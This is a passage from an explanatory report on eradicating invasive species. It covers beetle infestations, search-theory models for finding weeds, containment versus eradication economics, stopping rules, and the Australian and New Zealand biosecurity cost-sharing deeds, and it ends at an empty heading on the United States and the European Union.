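After roughly a decade undetected, the longhorned beetle required regulated zones of 285 square kilometres around Worcester, 147 in Ohio and about 150 in South Carolina. After a similar time, the ash borer had infested thousands of square miles. The detection times differ much too little to explain the difference in area.

Speed of spread explains more of the difference. A circle of 285 square kilometres has a radius of 9.5 km, so the Worcester population had spread by less than 1 km a year on average. The ash borer's zone of dead trees initially advanced about four times as fast, which alone would give it sixteen times the area in the same number of years. Satellite colonies added to the ash borer's area.

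Comparisons between longhorned beetle infestations give better evidence for the value of finding one while it is small. In Boston, crews found only a handful of infested trees, removed all the host trees in a small area, and finished in four years. The Worcester campaign is in its nineteenth year. Both Massachusetts cities had the same species, so the beetle's general biology can't explain the difference.

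The citrus longhorned beetle, a close relative, was found at an even earlier stage of invasion. In August 2001 a nursery owner in Tukwila, Washington, found one in an imported bonsai tree, and inspectors suspected that up to five had escaped. The state felled about 1,000 possible host trees nearby and injected insecticide into another 1,500. Surveys through 2005 found no sign of the beetle. The federal government paid about $2.2 million of the cost.

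Nobody knows whether the beetles that escaped at Tukwila would have founded a population, and Boston's infestation may have been small for reasons other than its age. The Asian longhorned beetle's establishment phase is poorly understood, partly because agencies have to remove populations quickly (Hull-Sanders, Pepper and colleagues, 2017, *Description of an establishment event by the invasive Asian longhorned beetle*).

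A fairly small infestation can still take a long time to eradicate. In Cornuda, Italy, crews felled just over 2,000 trees, yet the campaign took 11 years (Marchioro and Faccoli, 2021, *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy*).

### Flight, visible damage and choice of host

One American official called the longhorned beetle "lazy" because it tends to stay on the tree where it emerged. In a Chinese experiment, researchers released nearly 40,000 marked beetles and estimated from the 395 they recaptured that 98% would travel less than 920 metres. Such experiments can easily miss rare long flights, and Trotter and colleagues inferred one move of more than 7 km in Massachusetts.

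Research cited by APHIS suggests that a mated female ash borer, by contrast, can fly up to 12.5 miles a day. The agency says some might cover more than 100 miles in a lifetime, but the tree-ring data suggest that few do. People probably caused many of the long jumps by moving firewood and nursery trees, and the ash borer happened to arrive near nurseries that were supplying a housing boom.

How fast a species spreads also depends on where it is. *Invasive Populations of the Emerald Ash Borer Agrilus planipennis* reports that the ash borer spread slowly and locally in St Petersburg, Russia, probably because of cool, wet summers and freezing winters. The longhorned beetle made more middle-distance moves in South Carolina than in Ohio, perhaps because the climate was warmer or maples were scarcer.

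Visible damage probably helped detection more after a beetle was discovered than before. The longhorned beetle is black with white spots, grows up to 1.5 inches long, and leaves a round hole slightly wider than a pencil. The ash borer's holes are only 3–4 mm across, and *First Detection and Delimiting Survey of the Emerald Ash Borer* notes that a newly infested tree may have a healthy-looking crown. Still, the longhorned beetle went unnoticed in New York for about a decade, even though it is more conspicuous. Once people knew what to look for, their reports helped crews find further infestations.

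Even trained crews often miss the longhorned beetle's holes, which may be high in the crown. Surveyors on the ground detect an estimated 30% of infestations, and tree climbers detect 70%. Even if misses were independent from one survey to the next, three ground surveys would miss 34% of infestations and two climbing surveys would miss 9%.

The effect of host choice is less clear. The ash borer depends mostly on ash, though it can attack all 16 North American ash species. The longhorned beetle attacks 12 genera of North American hardwoods, so crews have many more trees to inspect. But a beetle surrounded by suitable trees has little need to fly far. *A review of non-microbial biological control strategies against the Asian longhorned beetle* reports that the beetle strongly prefers maples, which helps crews decide where to search first.

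Of these differences, speed of spread, including spread by people, probably had the largest effect on how much ground each beetle occupied when officials found it. After that, the longhorned beetle's visibility made it easier to map and remove.

### Separating detection time from biology

To measure how much detection time matters, researchers would need many infestations of both beetles, each dated by tree rings, with records of the area when found, the money spent and the outcome. They could then compare young and old infestations of the same species, and infestations of the two species at the same age. Holding area constant would hide much of the effect of detection time, as with reaction time in the comparison of 136 eradication campaigns.

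Such a data set would include few young ash borer infestations, because the beetle has typically been present for at least three to five years when surveys first detect it. Crews in Ohio and Indiana felled trees in outlying colonies that were much smaller than the main infestation, but the campaigns failed. These failures are some evidence that the beetle's biology, or the lack of a good lure, would have made an early response fail too. But some of those colonies were already several years old, money was short, and more beetles could keep arriving from Michigan.

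A better test would be to find an isolated colony in its first year or two and remove every ash for several kilometres around it, with no other colony close enough to reinfest the area. If several such campaigns succeeded, late detection would look like the main reason for the failure in Michigan. If they failed despite adequate funding, the better explanation would be the beetle's biology and poor detection tools.

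### When to survey and when to fell at once

After finding a beetle, an agency can survey the surrounding trees before deciding which to fell, or fell likely hosts immediately. Yemshanov and colleagues modelled this choice for the Mississauga infestation. They divided greater Toronto into 400-by-400-metre blocks and used road traffic to generate 2,400 scenarios of where the beetle might have spread. They then used the model to find the cheapest plan that would achieve a given chance of eradication in a given share of the scenarios. Inspecting a tree costs $6.83 and removing one costs $1,000.

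The calculation depends on how much a survey reveals about the trees left standing. If a share θ of the trees in a block is infested and inspectors detect a share γ of those, then after crews fell the detected trees, the chance that any one remaining tree is infested is:

θ(1 − γ)/(1 − γθ)

Take a block of 1,000 host trees with θ = 0.2%, or two infested trees. To have a 95% chance that no infested tree is left, crews would have to fell:

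| Plan | Trees felled | Cost, including any survey |
|---|---|---|
| No survey | 975 | $975,000 |
| Survey that detects 70% | 915 | $922,000 |
| Survey that detects 95% | 489 | $496,000 |

A survey pays for itself in this block at either detection rate. But if crews must survey 20 such blocks and only one is infested, the surveys cost $137,000. They save only $60,000 in felling at 70% detection, compared with $486,000 at 95%.

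The model's results follow the same pattern. Surveying first was cheapest where the regulated area was small and detection was very good. At the 70% detection rate the researchers assumed for trained inspectors in Toronto, felling at once had the lowest expected cost. If managers instead wanted to limit the worst possible costs, surveying first was best at 70% detection for areas up to about 160 hectares, but above 500 hectares it was best only if the detection rate was at least 80%. The Mississauga quarantine covered about 4,600 hectares.

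In the 20-block example, felling at once without a survey is cheaper only if crews already know which block is infested. If they don't, they would have to fell about 19 of the 20 blocks, at a cost of $19 million. The model's published equations set the number of trees to fell separately for each scenario, even when nobody has surveyed, so they seem to assume that managers already have this knowledge. That would understate the cost of felling without a survey, especially over large areas.

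The model supports immediate felling more strongly near known infested trees. The beetle is likely to be present there, and a survey that misses 30% of infested trees can't justify sparing many trees. Crews in Toronto did roughly this, removing infested trees and nearby high-risk hosts without waiting for a full survey. Farther out, where most blocks are probably clean, an agency still has to survey to know where to cut.

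## Mapping an infestation, choosing a response and proving it gone

In 1992 branched broomrape, a weed that parasitises many broadleaved crops, was found in South Australia. Crews wiped out the infestation by fumigating the soil with methyl bromide. Over the next seven years people found 22 more infestations within 15 kilometres before the authorities surveyed widely and declared a quarantine area. By 2008 the count had reached 260 infestations on 7,450 hectares, and the eradication campaign was costing about A$4 million a year, according to Panetta, Cacho and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes*.

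The fumigation worked, but nobody knew how far the weed had already spread. Panetta and colleagues note that weed campaigns have rarely begun with the full extent of the infestation known. Any part left off the map keeps spreading untreated. If a weed covers 100 hectares and doubles its area every year, a crew that clears 95 hectares completely but never finds the other five will face 80 hectares four years later.

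To be confident of the boundary, crews usually search outward until they have crossed a belt of clean ground at least as wide as the distance the species normally spreads. They also have to search farther away, because people and vehicles carry seeds and insects across that belt. In South Australia, surveyors check distant properties linked to infested ones. A clean belt is informative only if searchers would probably have found the species had it been present.

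### How much searching is enough

Search theory began as a way of finding military targets, such as ships seen from aircraft. Cacho, Hester and Spring (2007), in *Applying search theory to determine the feasibility of eradicating an invasive population*, use it to work out how much effort a weed campaign needs. The central quantity is coverage, the area effectively searched divided by the total area:

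c = STR/A

Here S is the searcher's speed, T the time spent, A the area and R the effective sweep width, which measures how easy the plant is to see. A walker spots most of the plants close to the path and few of those far away. If a searcher instead found every plant within a strip of width R and none outside it, they would find the same number. An agency can measure R by placing real or artificial plants at known distances from a marked path and recording which ones its staff notice.

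If searchers wander at random, they cross some places several times and others never. On average they cover each spot c times, and the chance that they miss a particular spot altogether is e^(−c). The chance of finding a given plant is therefore:

p = 1 − e^(−c)

Searching along evenly spaced parallel tracks wastes less effort. The table compares the two patterns on 100 hectares, using Cacho and colleagues' assumed walking speed of 1 km an hour and sweep width of 20 metres.

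| Coverage | Hours of searching | Plants found, random search | Plants found, parallel tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 39% | 47% |
| 1 | 50 | 63% | 79% |
| 2 | 100 | 86% | 99% |
| 3 | 150 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

So a crew that has covered the whole area once (c = 1) has probably missed between a fifth and a third of the plants. The random figure is safer for planning because thick scrub and steep ground make it hard to keep to straight tracks. If the plant is harder to see and the sweep width halves to 10 metres, every entry in the hours column doubles.

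Searching more each year shortens an eradication, up to a point. Cacho and colleagues simulated a weed whose seeds survive for up to five years, with crews killing 95% of the plants they find. With an hour of searching per hectare each year, eradication took 15 years, and further effort hardly shortened it. The cheapest plan used about half an hour per hectare each year and took 31 years, costing $1,827 a hectare in present value, compared with $1,972 for the 15-year plan.

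On these numbers, an agency can halve the length of the campaign for 8% more money. The true difference is probably smaller, and the shorter campaign may even be cheaper, because the calculation leaves out the yearly cost of running the programme and getting crews to the site. A 31-year campaign also needs its funding renewed many more times. The dollar figures are only illustrative, because the labour and herbicide costs come from one small data set on quinine trees in the Galápagos.

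### Whether removal can outpace growth

The most basic requirement for eradication is that crews can remove individuals faster than the population replaces them, at every density. In 1995, Bomford and O'Brien listed this first among six criteria for eradicating vertebrate pests.

Search theory puts numbers on this test. If a population doubles each year, crews must kill more than half of it annually to make it shrink. If treatment kills 95% of the individuals they find, they must find at least 53%, which requires a coverage of about 0.75 under random search. At a coverage of 0.6, they would find 45% and kill 43%, so the population would still grow every year.

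The words "at every density" matter because removal often gets harder as a pest becomes scarce. Suppose hunters can kill 60% of a herd of 1,000 animals each year but only 40% of a herd of 20. If the herd doubles after each hunt, the hunters will reduce it at first, then find that it stops shrinking well before it reaches zero. Their early results would look excellent. (An Allee effect would help them, but only if the threshold lies above the size at which the hunting stalls.)

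Bomford and O'Brien's other criteria are that managers can stop new arrivals, put every breeding animal at risk, and detect the pest when it is scarce. The benefits must also justify the costs, and the social and political setting must be suitable. Managers usually cannot put every breeding animal at risk once crayfish are established. *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* reports that traps catch some sizes of crayfish better than others and can select for animals that avoid them, while burrows shelter other crayfish. Even intensive trapping rarely eradicates established crayfish.

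Panetta and Timmins (2004) wrote about how to assess the feasibility of eradicating weeds. Weeds need to be assessed separately mainly because crews can't see or kill seeds in the soil. In Cacho, Spring and colleagues (2006), *Evaluating the feasibility of eradicating an invasion*, seed longevity, germination rate, search speed and the share of treated plants that die were among the variables that most affected how long a simulated campaign lasted. Each seed that germinates leaves one fewer in the soil, but if the seedling matures before crews reach it, it will add far more.

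How long crews have to find and kill plants before they seed depends on the species. Branched broomrape sets seed less than two weeks after it emerges, too soon for anyone to find and kill every plant, so the South Australian campaign relies mostly on keeping broomrape's host plants from growing. Chromolaena, a tropical shrub that Australia has been trying to eradicate from northern Queensland, takes at least four months to mature. That should make it easier to eradicate, but Panetta and colleagues report that staff visited some sites irregularly and had trouble treating others on time. With such limited access, plants probably seeded freely.

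Managers can sometimes attack the seeds directly. Ethylene gas makes the seeds of witchweed, another parasite, germinate without a host, and it helped clear one infestation in about three years. Broomrape seeds don't respond to ethylene. Methyl bromide destroys them but costs about A$20,000 a hectare, or A$149 million for the whole infested area. The South Australian managers planned to use it only once they had reduced the area to about 200 hectares. Given the campaign's 2008 performance, that could cut 20 years from a 50-year programme.

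Managers can arrange these questions as a decision tree. If no available method can make the population shrink at every density, eradication is not feasible. If a method exists, managers ask whether it can reach every breeding individual, whether they can detect the last few, and whether they can keep more from arriving. If any answer is no, eradication is not feasible until that changes. Managers consider cost and public consent last.

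Managers can start before they have firm answers on every criterion. Advisers to New Zealand's successful campaign against the great white butterfly scored each criterion as not met, marginally met or substantially met, and repeated the scoring during the campaign. Managers could see from the poor scores what to fix first. The advisers became more optimistic even as the butterfly's known range grew, because they were also learning that crews could find and kill it.

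### When containment costs less than eradication

Eradication may be feasible but still a poor use of money. *Managing breaches of containment and eradication of invasive plant populations* (Fletcher, Westcott and colleagues, 2015) compares the cost of eradication with that of containment for a circular weed infestation of radius r. Seeds travel up to a distance d beyond its edge, into a buffer zone. To eradicate the weed, crews must search both the infestation and the buffer every year for the s years it takes the seeds in the soil to run out. To contain it, they need to search only the buffer, but must do so indefinitely.

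For an infestation with a radius of 700 metres, a buffer of 100 metres and seeds that last five years, eradication means searching 201 hectares a year for five years, and containment means searching 47 hectares a year forever. If the model discounts future spending at 5% a year, eradication costs as much as searching 870 hectares today and containment as much as searching 942, so eradication is slightly cheaper. If the seeds last ten years, eradication costs as much as searching 1,553 hectares today, and containment is much cheaper.

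For a discount rate δ, the two costs are equal when

r² = (r + d)²(1 + δ)^(−s)

which gives a critical radius of

r* = d/((1 + δ)^(s/2) − 1)

Containment is the cheaper option only above this radius. For a weed that spreads 100 metres, the critical radius corresponds to these infested areas:

| Seed life | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 187 hectares | 43 hectares |
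| 10 years | 41 hectares | 8 hectares |
| 20 years | 8 hectares | 1 hectare |

The areas in the table depend on the species, unlike the hectare thresholds from Californian weeds. A weed that disperses a long way is hard to eradicate, but it is even harder to contain because crews must patrol a wider buffer forever. If seeds travel twice as far, each area in the table therefore quadruples.

The comparison includes only the cost of searching and removal. Under containment the weed goes on doing damage inside the infested zone, and counting that damage would strengthen the case for eradication. But the model also assumes that eradication takes no longer than the seeds live. In simulations by Cacho and colleagues, eradicating a weed whose seeds live five years took at least 15 years, because crews missed plants that then set more seed. Using 15 years in the formula, at 5%, reduces the critical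 area from 187 hectares to 16. Managers who overestimate how many plants their crews find will therefore choose eradication too often.

### Containment as a fallback

Government plans often treat containment as a fallback for when eradication fails. Australia's plans for 20 nationally significant weeds, published in 2000, mentioned containment for 18 of them, and a 2012 review added it for the other two. Many of the plans gave little detail about how containment would work.

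Fletcher and colleagues tested this habit by asking which setbacks should make a manager switch. They considered eradication campaigns that had been the right choice to begin with, and six ways in which such a campaign can go wrong:

| Setback | Is switching to containment justified? |
|---|---|
| Plants set seed inside the infested zone | No |
| Plants set seed in the buffer | Sometimes |
| Seeds from such plants land beyond the buffer, but crews remove the seedlings | Sometimes |
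| Seeds travel farther than managers had assumed, but crews remove the seedlings | No |
| Plants set seed just beyond the buffer | Sometimes |
| A separate colony sets seed far away | No |

Switching from eradication to containment makes sense only if the infested zone has grown past the critical radius and the two options were already close in cost. If plants set seed inside the infested zone, the campaign has to restart its count of years. That is discouraging, but the choice from then on is the same as it was on the first day. If seeds turn out to travel farther than expected, the case for eradication gets stronger because the buffer has to be wider. Either plan requires eradicating a distant colony separately.

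Containment also needs many of the same skills as eradication. *A review and refinement of the concept of containment* points out that seeds will sooner or later cross any boundary, so an agency must be able to eradicate the new patches outside it. The paper concludes that many infestations are no easier to contain than to eradicate. If managers can control neither the carriers of the seed nor the chance of missing new patches, they have to rely much more on stopping plants inside the infestation from seeding (*Beyond fecundity control*), which is much of the work that containment was supposed to avoid.

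### When waiting or doing nothing is cheaper

Olson and Roy (2003), in *The Economics of Controlling a Biological Invasion*, include damage as well as control costs, and allow managers to remove any amount of the invader each year. Their general result depends on several functions, but a simple case gives the main idea. Suppose removing one unit of the invader costs k. If managers leave it, it does damage D this year and grows to g units by next year, each of which again costs k to remove. Removing it now is cheaper if

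k < D + gk/(1 + δ)

When the population grows faster than the discount rate, early removal pays even if the damage is tiny, because the last term alone exceeds k. If the discount rate is 5% and the population grows by only 2% a year, removal pays only when a year's damage exceeds about 3% of the cost of removal. Below that, the cheapest policy is to leave a small population alone. Faster growth strengthens the case for eradication, provided eradication is feasible.

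This reasoning weakens when the last individuals are expensive to find. Olson and Roy cite evidence that removing the final 1–10% of an invasion can cost as much as removing the rest. A small population may then cost nearly as much to clear as a somewhat larger one, so waiting can save money. If clearance costs $100,000 now and $104,000 next year, the later cost is about $99,000 in today's money at a 5% discount rate. Waiting is cheaper if the invader does less than about $950 of damage in the meantime. In some versions of the model, the best policy is to ignore the invader until its population is large enough to control cheaply, cut it back, and repeat.

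If clearance costs rise as area to the power 0.85, as in the records of successful eradications, they outpace a 5% discount rate when the infested area grows by more than about 6% a year. Most invaders in the steep part of the curve spread much faster than that. Slow or stalled populations are the best candidates for waiting, but they include sleeper populations like the water fleas of Lake Mendota, whose growth rate changed abruptly. The model assumes that managers know how the population will grow. It also assumes that an eradicated species can't return, which overstates the value of eradication where new arrivals are likely.

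Some simulations of real species favour delaying control. *Integrating Spread Dynamics and Economics of Timber Production to Manage Chinese Tallow* finds that the total cost of Chinese tallow, a tree that invades forests in the southern United States, is lowest when control begins once the tree has invaded 5% of the area. Starting sooner reduced the damage, but by less than the cost of the extra searching. The same paper cites advice to postpone control of miconia, another invasive tree, in Hawaii until surveys had found 1,400 trees on Oahu and 2,300 on Molokai. Both results depend on search costs, so a cheaper way of finding scattered trees could reverse them.

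Some economic work supports the order of aims on the invasion curve. Fletcher and colleagues cite a 1998 analysis of the spongy moth in which the best policy changed from eradication to slowing the spread, and then to doing nothing, as the infested area grew. But the areas at which the best policy changes vary so much between species that it could be best to eradicate a ten-hectare patch of one weed but only contain a patch of another that is the same size. Sometimes containment is never the best policy, because it would cost more than either eradicating the species or tolerating it.

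Slow invaders also stay on the low part of the curve for longer than the drawing suggests. *The cost of doing nothing about a sleeper weed* (2023), a paper on a South American grass in New Zealand, argues that eradicating or containing slow-spreading weeds may remain realistic many years after they naturalise. People rarely find fast-spreading species in time. An agency that decides by how long a species has been present could therefore give up on slow spreaders too early and act against fast ones too late.

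### How sure an agency can be that a pest is gone

Once crews stop finding a pest, they have to judge whether it is gone or merely scarce. Suppose they think there is an even chance that some individuals remain, and they then make three searches, each with a coverage of 1. If the pest is there, each search has a 37% chance of missing it, and all three will miss it about 5% of the time. If it isn't there, all three will certainly find nothing. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

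chance it remains = (0.5 × 0.05)/(0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If crews had assumed a 90% chance at the start that the pest remained, three clean searches would lower it only to about 31%, and six would lower it to about 2%.

The searches must also be independent, and with weeds they may not be. If there is a 50% chance that all the surviving seeds lay dormant during the three searches, even perfect searchers would often have found nothing, and the chance that the weed remains is about 34%. Weed campaigns therefore usually count clean years rather than clean searches. The South Australian campaign requires 12 for each broomrape infestation, and the Queensland campaign requires seven for chromolaena. Even those may be too few. Panetta and colleagues report that chromolaena reappeared at an unexpectedly high rate in infestations that were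 in their seventh year without plants, although there were only seven such infestations.

Managers on Phillip Island, in the Australian state of Victoria, had hunted, baited and trapped foxes since 1980 to protect a colony of little penguins. *Killing off alien invaders* (2014) describes a model by Rout, Kirkwood and others that used records of effort and kills to estimate how much more work was needed. It estimated that managers would need six more years to be 90% certain that the foxes were gone, and nine to be 95% certain. If annual spending stayed level, the last three years would cost half as much as the first six and reduce the remaining doubt from 10% to 5%.

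An agency with a good network of traps can calculate the chance that a pest is still present at each place. In *Population probability models for insect eradication*, Kean (2011) estimated how many males a hidden population of painted apple moths in Auckland would produce and how far away each pheromone trap could attract them. These estimates gave the daily chance that the traps would catch a moth if moths were breeding at a given spot. As days passed without a catch, the chance that moths were still there fell, faster near traps than far from them, and mapping it showed where risk remained.

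In the model, the main infested areas were probably clear by the middle of 2005. Traps caught some moths afterwards, but the moths' DNA and the chemical isotopes in their bodies suggested that they came from small new incursions rather than from survivors of the campaign. A wild population could plausibly have survived in one suburb, Ōtāhuhu, in 2005, though it was very unlikely to have lasted to the end of 2006. Physical evidence of where an insect grew up is valuable because it helps distinguish survivors from new arrivals, which is also the central question in the Californian fruit fly dispute.

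Often nobody knows how likely a search is to find a species that is still present. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* uses the pattern of past sightings instead. In the simplest version, if people saw a species eight times at random moments over ten years and then not at all for five, the chance of that five-year gap while the species was still present and equally visible is (10/15)^8, or about 4%. Equal visibility is a less safe assumption during an eradication campaign, because a population that crews have nearly destroyed is seen less often.

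### When to stop looking

However many surveys find nothing, there is still some chance that the species is present. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, call complete certainty fanciful and object to arbitrary standards such as a 5% or 1% chance that the species remains. They propose that managers stop surveying when the expected cost of continuing outweighs the expected benefit.

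In a simplified version, another survey is worth doing if it costs less than the chance of finding the pest multiplied by the loss that finding it would prevent. Suppose the pest is again as likely to be present as absent, and a $20,000 survey has a 63% chance of finding it if it is present. Finding it would prevent an escape costing $2 million.

| Clean surveys so far | Chance the pest remains | Expected benefit of one more survey |
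|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | $151,000 |
| 3 | 4.7% | $60,000 |
| 4 | 1.8% | $23,000 |
| 5 | 0.7% | $8,000 |

The managers should stop after five clean surveys. If an escape would cost only $200,000, they should stop after two, even with a 12% chance that the pest remains. A fixed 5% standard would make them stop too early in the first case and survey for too long in the second.

Regan and colleagues applied their method to the Australian campaign against bitterweed, a daisy that poisons livestock, and found that managers had been cautious about when to stop. The campaign ended four years after the last plants seemed to disappear. But *Killing off alien invaders* reports that a small infestation was found at the original site many years later. A stopping rule that accepts some risk will sometimes fail, so this one case doesn't refute it. The seeds may also have lived longer than anyone had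 assumed. Bitterweed is listed as a successful eradication in the Australian cost figures given earlier, so at least one of those successes looks doubtful.

### Signs that a campaign is failing

Managers need records to prove success, and they can use the same records to detect failure years before anyone acknowledges it. Panetta and colleagues classify each weed infestation as active if crews found plants in the past year and as monitored if they didn't. They track how much moves from active to monitored each year and how much moves back.

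Between 41% and 85% of active broomrape infestations became monitored each year, compared with 5–14% for chromolaena. By 2008, 78% of the broomrape area was under monitoring but only 10% of the chromolaena area. At 10% a year, with no setbacks at all, it would take about 90 years to reduce chromolaena's 13,276 active hectares to one. The full model, which includes setbacks, gave these estimates:

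| Weed | Shortest possible time from 2008 | Expected time at past performance |
|---|---|---|
| Branched broomrape | 22 years | 62 years |
| Chromolaena | 23 years | 248 years |

Even these estimates may be optimistic, because the model assumes that crews have already found every infestation. The main problem with broomrape was that it came back at cleared sites. Crews had more trouble clearing chromolaena sites at all, and a recent doubling of the budget was meant to help. The researchers wrote that without a major improvement, managers would have to regard chromolaena as impossible to eradicate.

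Burgman (2013), in *Improving decisions for invasive species management*, describes a corrected version of the eradograph, a chart that managers can use to follow a campaign's progress. Whatever the format, several patterns should worry them:

- Crews keep finding new infested ground, especially beyond the mapped edge, although they are searching no harder than before. In the first year or two this may just be good delimitation.
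- Few active sites become clear, or cleared sites keep relapsing after the first year, when some relapses are normal.
- Plants seed or insects breed before crews reach them.
- Catches fall only because there are fewer traps or shorter searches. Finds per hour of searching are a better guide than total finds.
- The estimated finishing date moves back by a year or more every year.

None of these proves that eradication is impossible, since a better lure, an extra crew or a new herbicide may fix the cause. If managers can't fix it with the money and methods they have, they should compare the costs of eradication, containment and tolerance again, based on the infestation's present size and excluding what they have already spent.

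## Agreeing money and legal powers before an invader arrives

Suppose that eradicating a newly found pest would cost $10 million and would be worth $9 million to each of three parties: the state where it was found, the national government, and the growers whose crop it eats. Eradication would be worth $27 million to them together, but none of them would pay the whole bill alone. Each does best if the other two pay, so each has a reason to argue that the others benefit more. The pest spreads while they negotiate. If the infested area doubles every year and the cost of eradication rises as area to the power 0.85, six months of talks would add about $3.4 million to the bill, slightly more than each party's equal share of the original cost.

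Growers may also have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose crews will destroy a $200,000 crop if the grower reports a strange insect, but the insect has a 40% chance of ruining the crop if the grower says nothing. Without repayment, reporting costs the grower $200,000, while silence costs $80,000 on average. If the government repays $180,000, reporting costs only $20,000. Partial repayment is enough to make reporting the less expensive choice in this case, as long as it exceeds $120,000.

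A cost-sharing deed is meant to solve both problems. Governments and industries sign it before any incursion, and it sets out who decides on a response and what share each party pays. Reaching agreement can still take years. Negotiations on Australia's deed for plant pests began in mid-2001, according to SeedQuest's *Western Australian Government approves ratification of world's first Emergency Plant Pest Response* (2005), and the deed took effect in October 2005. A four-year delay would do serious damage if an infestation were already spreading.

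### Australia's plant pest deed

The parties to the April 2026 version of Plant Health Australia's *Government and Plant Industry Cost Sharing Deed* (2026) are the national government, all eight state and territory governments, 37 industry bodies ranging from banana growers to truffle growers, and Plant Health Australia, the company that administers the deed.

A state or territory that learns of a suspected emergency pest must notify a national technical committee within 24 hours. If it is late, it can lose the right to share its costs with the other parties, unless they accept that it acted appropriately. The parties still share the cost of reimbursing growers, so growers aren't penalized for the state's delay. Industry bodies promise only to take reasonable steps to get their members to report within 24 hours.

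The technical committee includes the chief plant health manager of each state and territory and a representative of each affected industry. It advises on whether the organism qualifies as an emergency pest and whether eradication is feasible. Meanwhile, the state can start containing the pest. The state pays for this investigation phase, though the parties may share some of the cost later if they approve a response.

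A second group, made up of the heads of agriculture departments and the leaders of affected industries, decides whether to go ahead. The response plan must cover technical feasibility, the budget, how crews will show that the pest is gone, and at least a preliminary comparison of benefits and costs. Only parties that may have to pay can vote, and decisions on sharing costs must be unanimous. If the group does not decide within 30 days, the plan counts as rejected, but the committee can resubmit it.

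The split between government and industry depends on who would suffer if the pest stayed:

| Category | Main harm if the pest stays | Government pays | Industry pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Environment, health or public amenity, with little effect on commercial crops | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | Serious public losses and major costs to growers | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | Mainly growers, with moderate public costs | 50% | 50% |
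| 4 | Almost entirely growers | 20% | 80% |

If nobody has categorised a pest, the parties treat it as Category 3, or as Category 1 if it raises significant public health issues. If the affected industries can't agree within five days on how to divide their share, they pay equal amounts until the split is settled. After 15 days Plant Health Australia decides for them, subject to appeal. These defaults are probably more useful than the exact percentages, because they let crews start work before the parties agree.

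### A worked bill

Take an invented pest that attacks fruit trees and nursery plants. Orchards produce $800 million of fruit a year and nurseries $600 million of plants. The deed multiplies each industry's production value by a weight for how badly the pest would affect it. With weights of 75 for orchards and 25 for nurseries, the results are 60,000 and 15,000, so orchards pay 80% of the industry share and nurseries 20%. The national government pays half of the government share. If the response costs $10 million, the parties pay:

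| Payer | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | $4.0 million | $2.5 million | $1.0 million |
| States and territories | $4.0 million | $2.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Orchard industry | $1.6 million | $4.0 million | $6.4 million |
| Nursery industry | $0.4 million | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |

States and territories split their share of the cost according to how much of the affected crops each grows, or by population for Category 1. If the state with the outbreak grows 60%, it pays $1.5 million in Category 3 instead of the whole $10 million. Moving the pest from Category 3 to Category 2 saves orchardists $2.4 million.

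The deed also caps the shared bill. When a pest affects several industries, the usual limit is 1% of their combined production value, or $14 million in this case. If cost rises with area as before, an infestation about 50% larger than crews had thought would reach the limit. The parties must review the limit once spending reaches 90% of it, or a lower threshold that they have chosen.

Part of the money spent on a response compensates growers. Suppose a response plan requires a grain farmer to destroy a crop that would have sold for $200,000 and leave the land fallow for a year. The farmer saves $30,000 in harvesting costs but spends an extra $5,000 on cleaning machinery and loses $60,000 in profit from the fallow year, so the farmer can claim $235,000. Fruit growers can also claim for removing and replanting trees and for the years before new trees bear fruit, with deductions for the age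 of the orchard. The state must pay within 60 days of the valuation. Industries can raise their share of the money through the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Biosecurity Levies*, and the national government pays first if an industry doesn't have the money.

### Animal diseases and environmental pests

Animal Health Australia's *Government and Livestock Industry Cost Sharing Deed* (2015) has much the same structure, with an investigation phase, a response, a period for proving the disease is gone, and compensation. It uses the same four cost splits between government and industry. It covers 66 diseases, so a livestock owner and a state vet can usually look up the split before anyone finds a sick animal.

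Environmental pests are harder to deal with because there is often no industry to share the cost. The Australian Department of Agriculture publishes a separate national agreement between governments for pests and diseases that threaten the environment, social amenity or infrastructure. It applies only where no other arrangement does, and then only "by agreement of the parties", so much of the negotiation still happens after the pest or disease is found.

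### New Zealand's agreements and pending reforms

New Zealand amended its Biosecurity Act in 2012 to set up the Government Industry Agreement. By 2024, 23 industry sectors representing over 94% of primary production had signed, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Regulatory Impact Statement Biosecurity Act Amendment Bill Paper 5*. All signatories accept a common deed, but they negotiate cost shares in separate operational agreements instead of using fixed categories.

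The foot-and-mouth agreement took effect only in July 2025, 13 years after the law changed. Rural News Group (2025) reports that livestock industries will pay 40% of the cost of preparing for the disease and 15% of the cost of a response, up to NZ$450 million. That cap is 15% of NZ$3 billion, the minister's upper estimate for eradicating an outbreak. The government pays all response costs above NZ$3 billion, so the industries have less financial reason to keep costs down in the largest outbreaks. Dairy farmers will pay 41.85% of the industry share, according to Rural News Group, or up to NZ$188 million.

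For poultry diseases, the industry pays 40% or 45% of response costs under the Egg Producers Federation's *Poultry Industries Readiness and Response Operational Agreement 2025* (2025). The parties settled on these figures without agreeing on how much each side benefits, which seems sensible because settling the shares was the more pressing need. Poultry meat producers pay 62.5% of the industry share and egg producers pay 37.5%. The Egg Producers Federation's *The breakdown of the fiscal shares that apply under the Operational Agreement* (2025) explains that this split reflects the sizes of the two sectors and the higher disease risk of free-range laying hens.

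The Biosecurity Act also lets officials restrict access to a place, control the movement of goods and destroy infested property. The government wants to extend these powers. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Regulatory Impact Statement Proposed amendments to the Biosecurity Act 1993* (2025) covers faster emergency declarations, special regulations for biosecurity emergencies, and protection from liability for industries that have signed the agreement. The reforms Biosecurity Minister Andrew Hoggard announced in October 2025 included variable compensation, and he hoped to introduce a bill in 2026, according to Scoop's *$60 Billion Industry Protected With Biosecurity Improvements*.

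An industry that can collect money only after an outbreak has little to spend on preventing one. DairyNZ's *Biosecurity response levy* reports that in late 2025 dairy farmers voted to let their response levy also pay for preparation.

### The United States and the European Union

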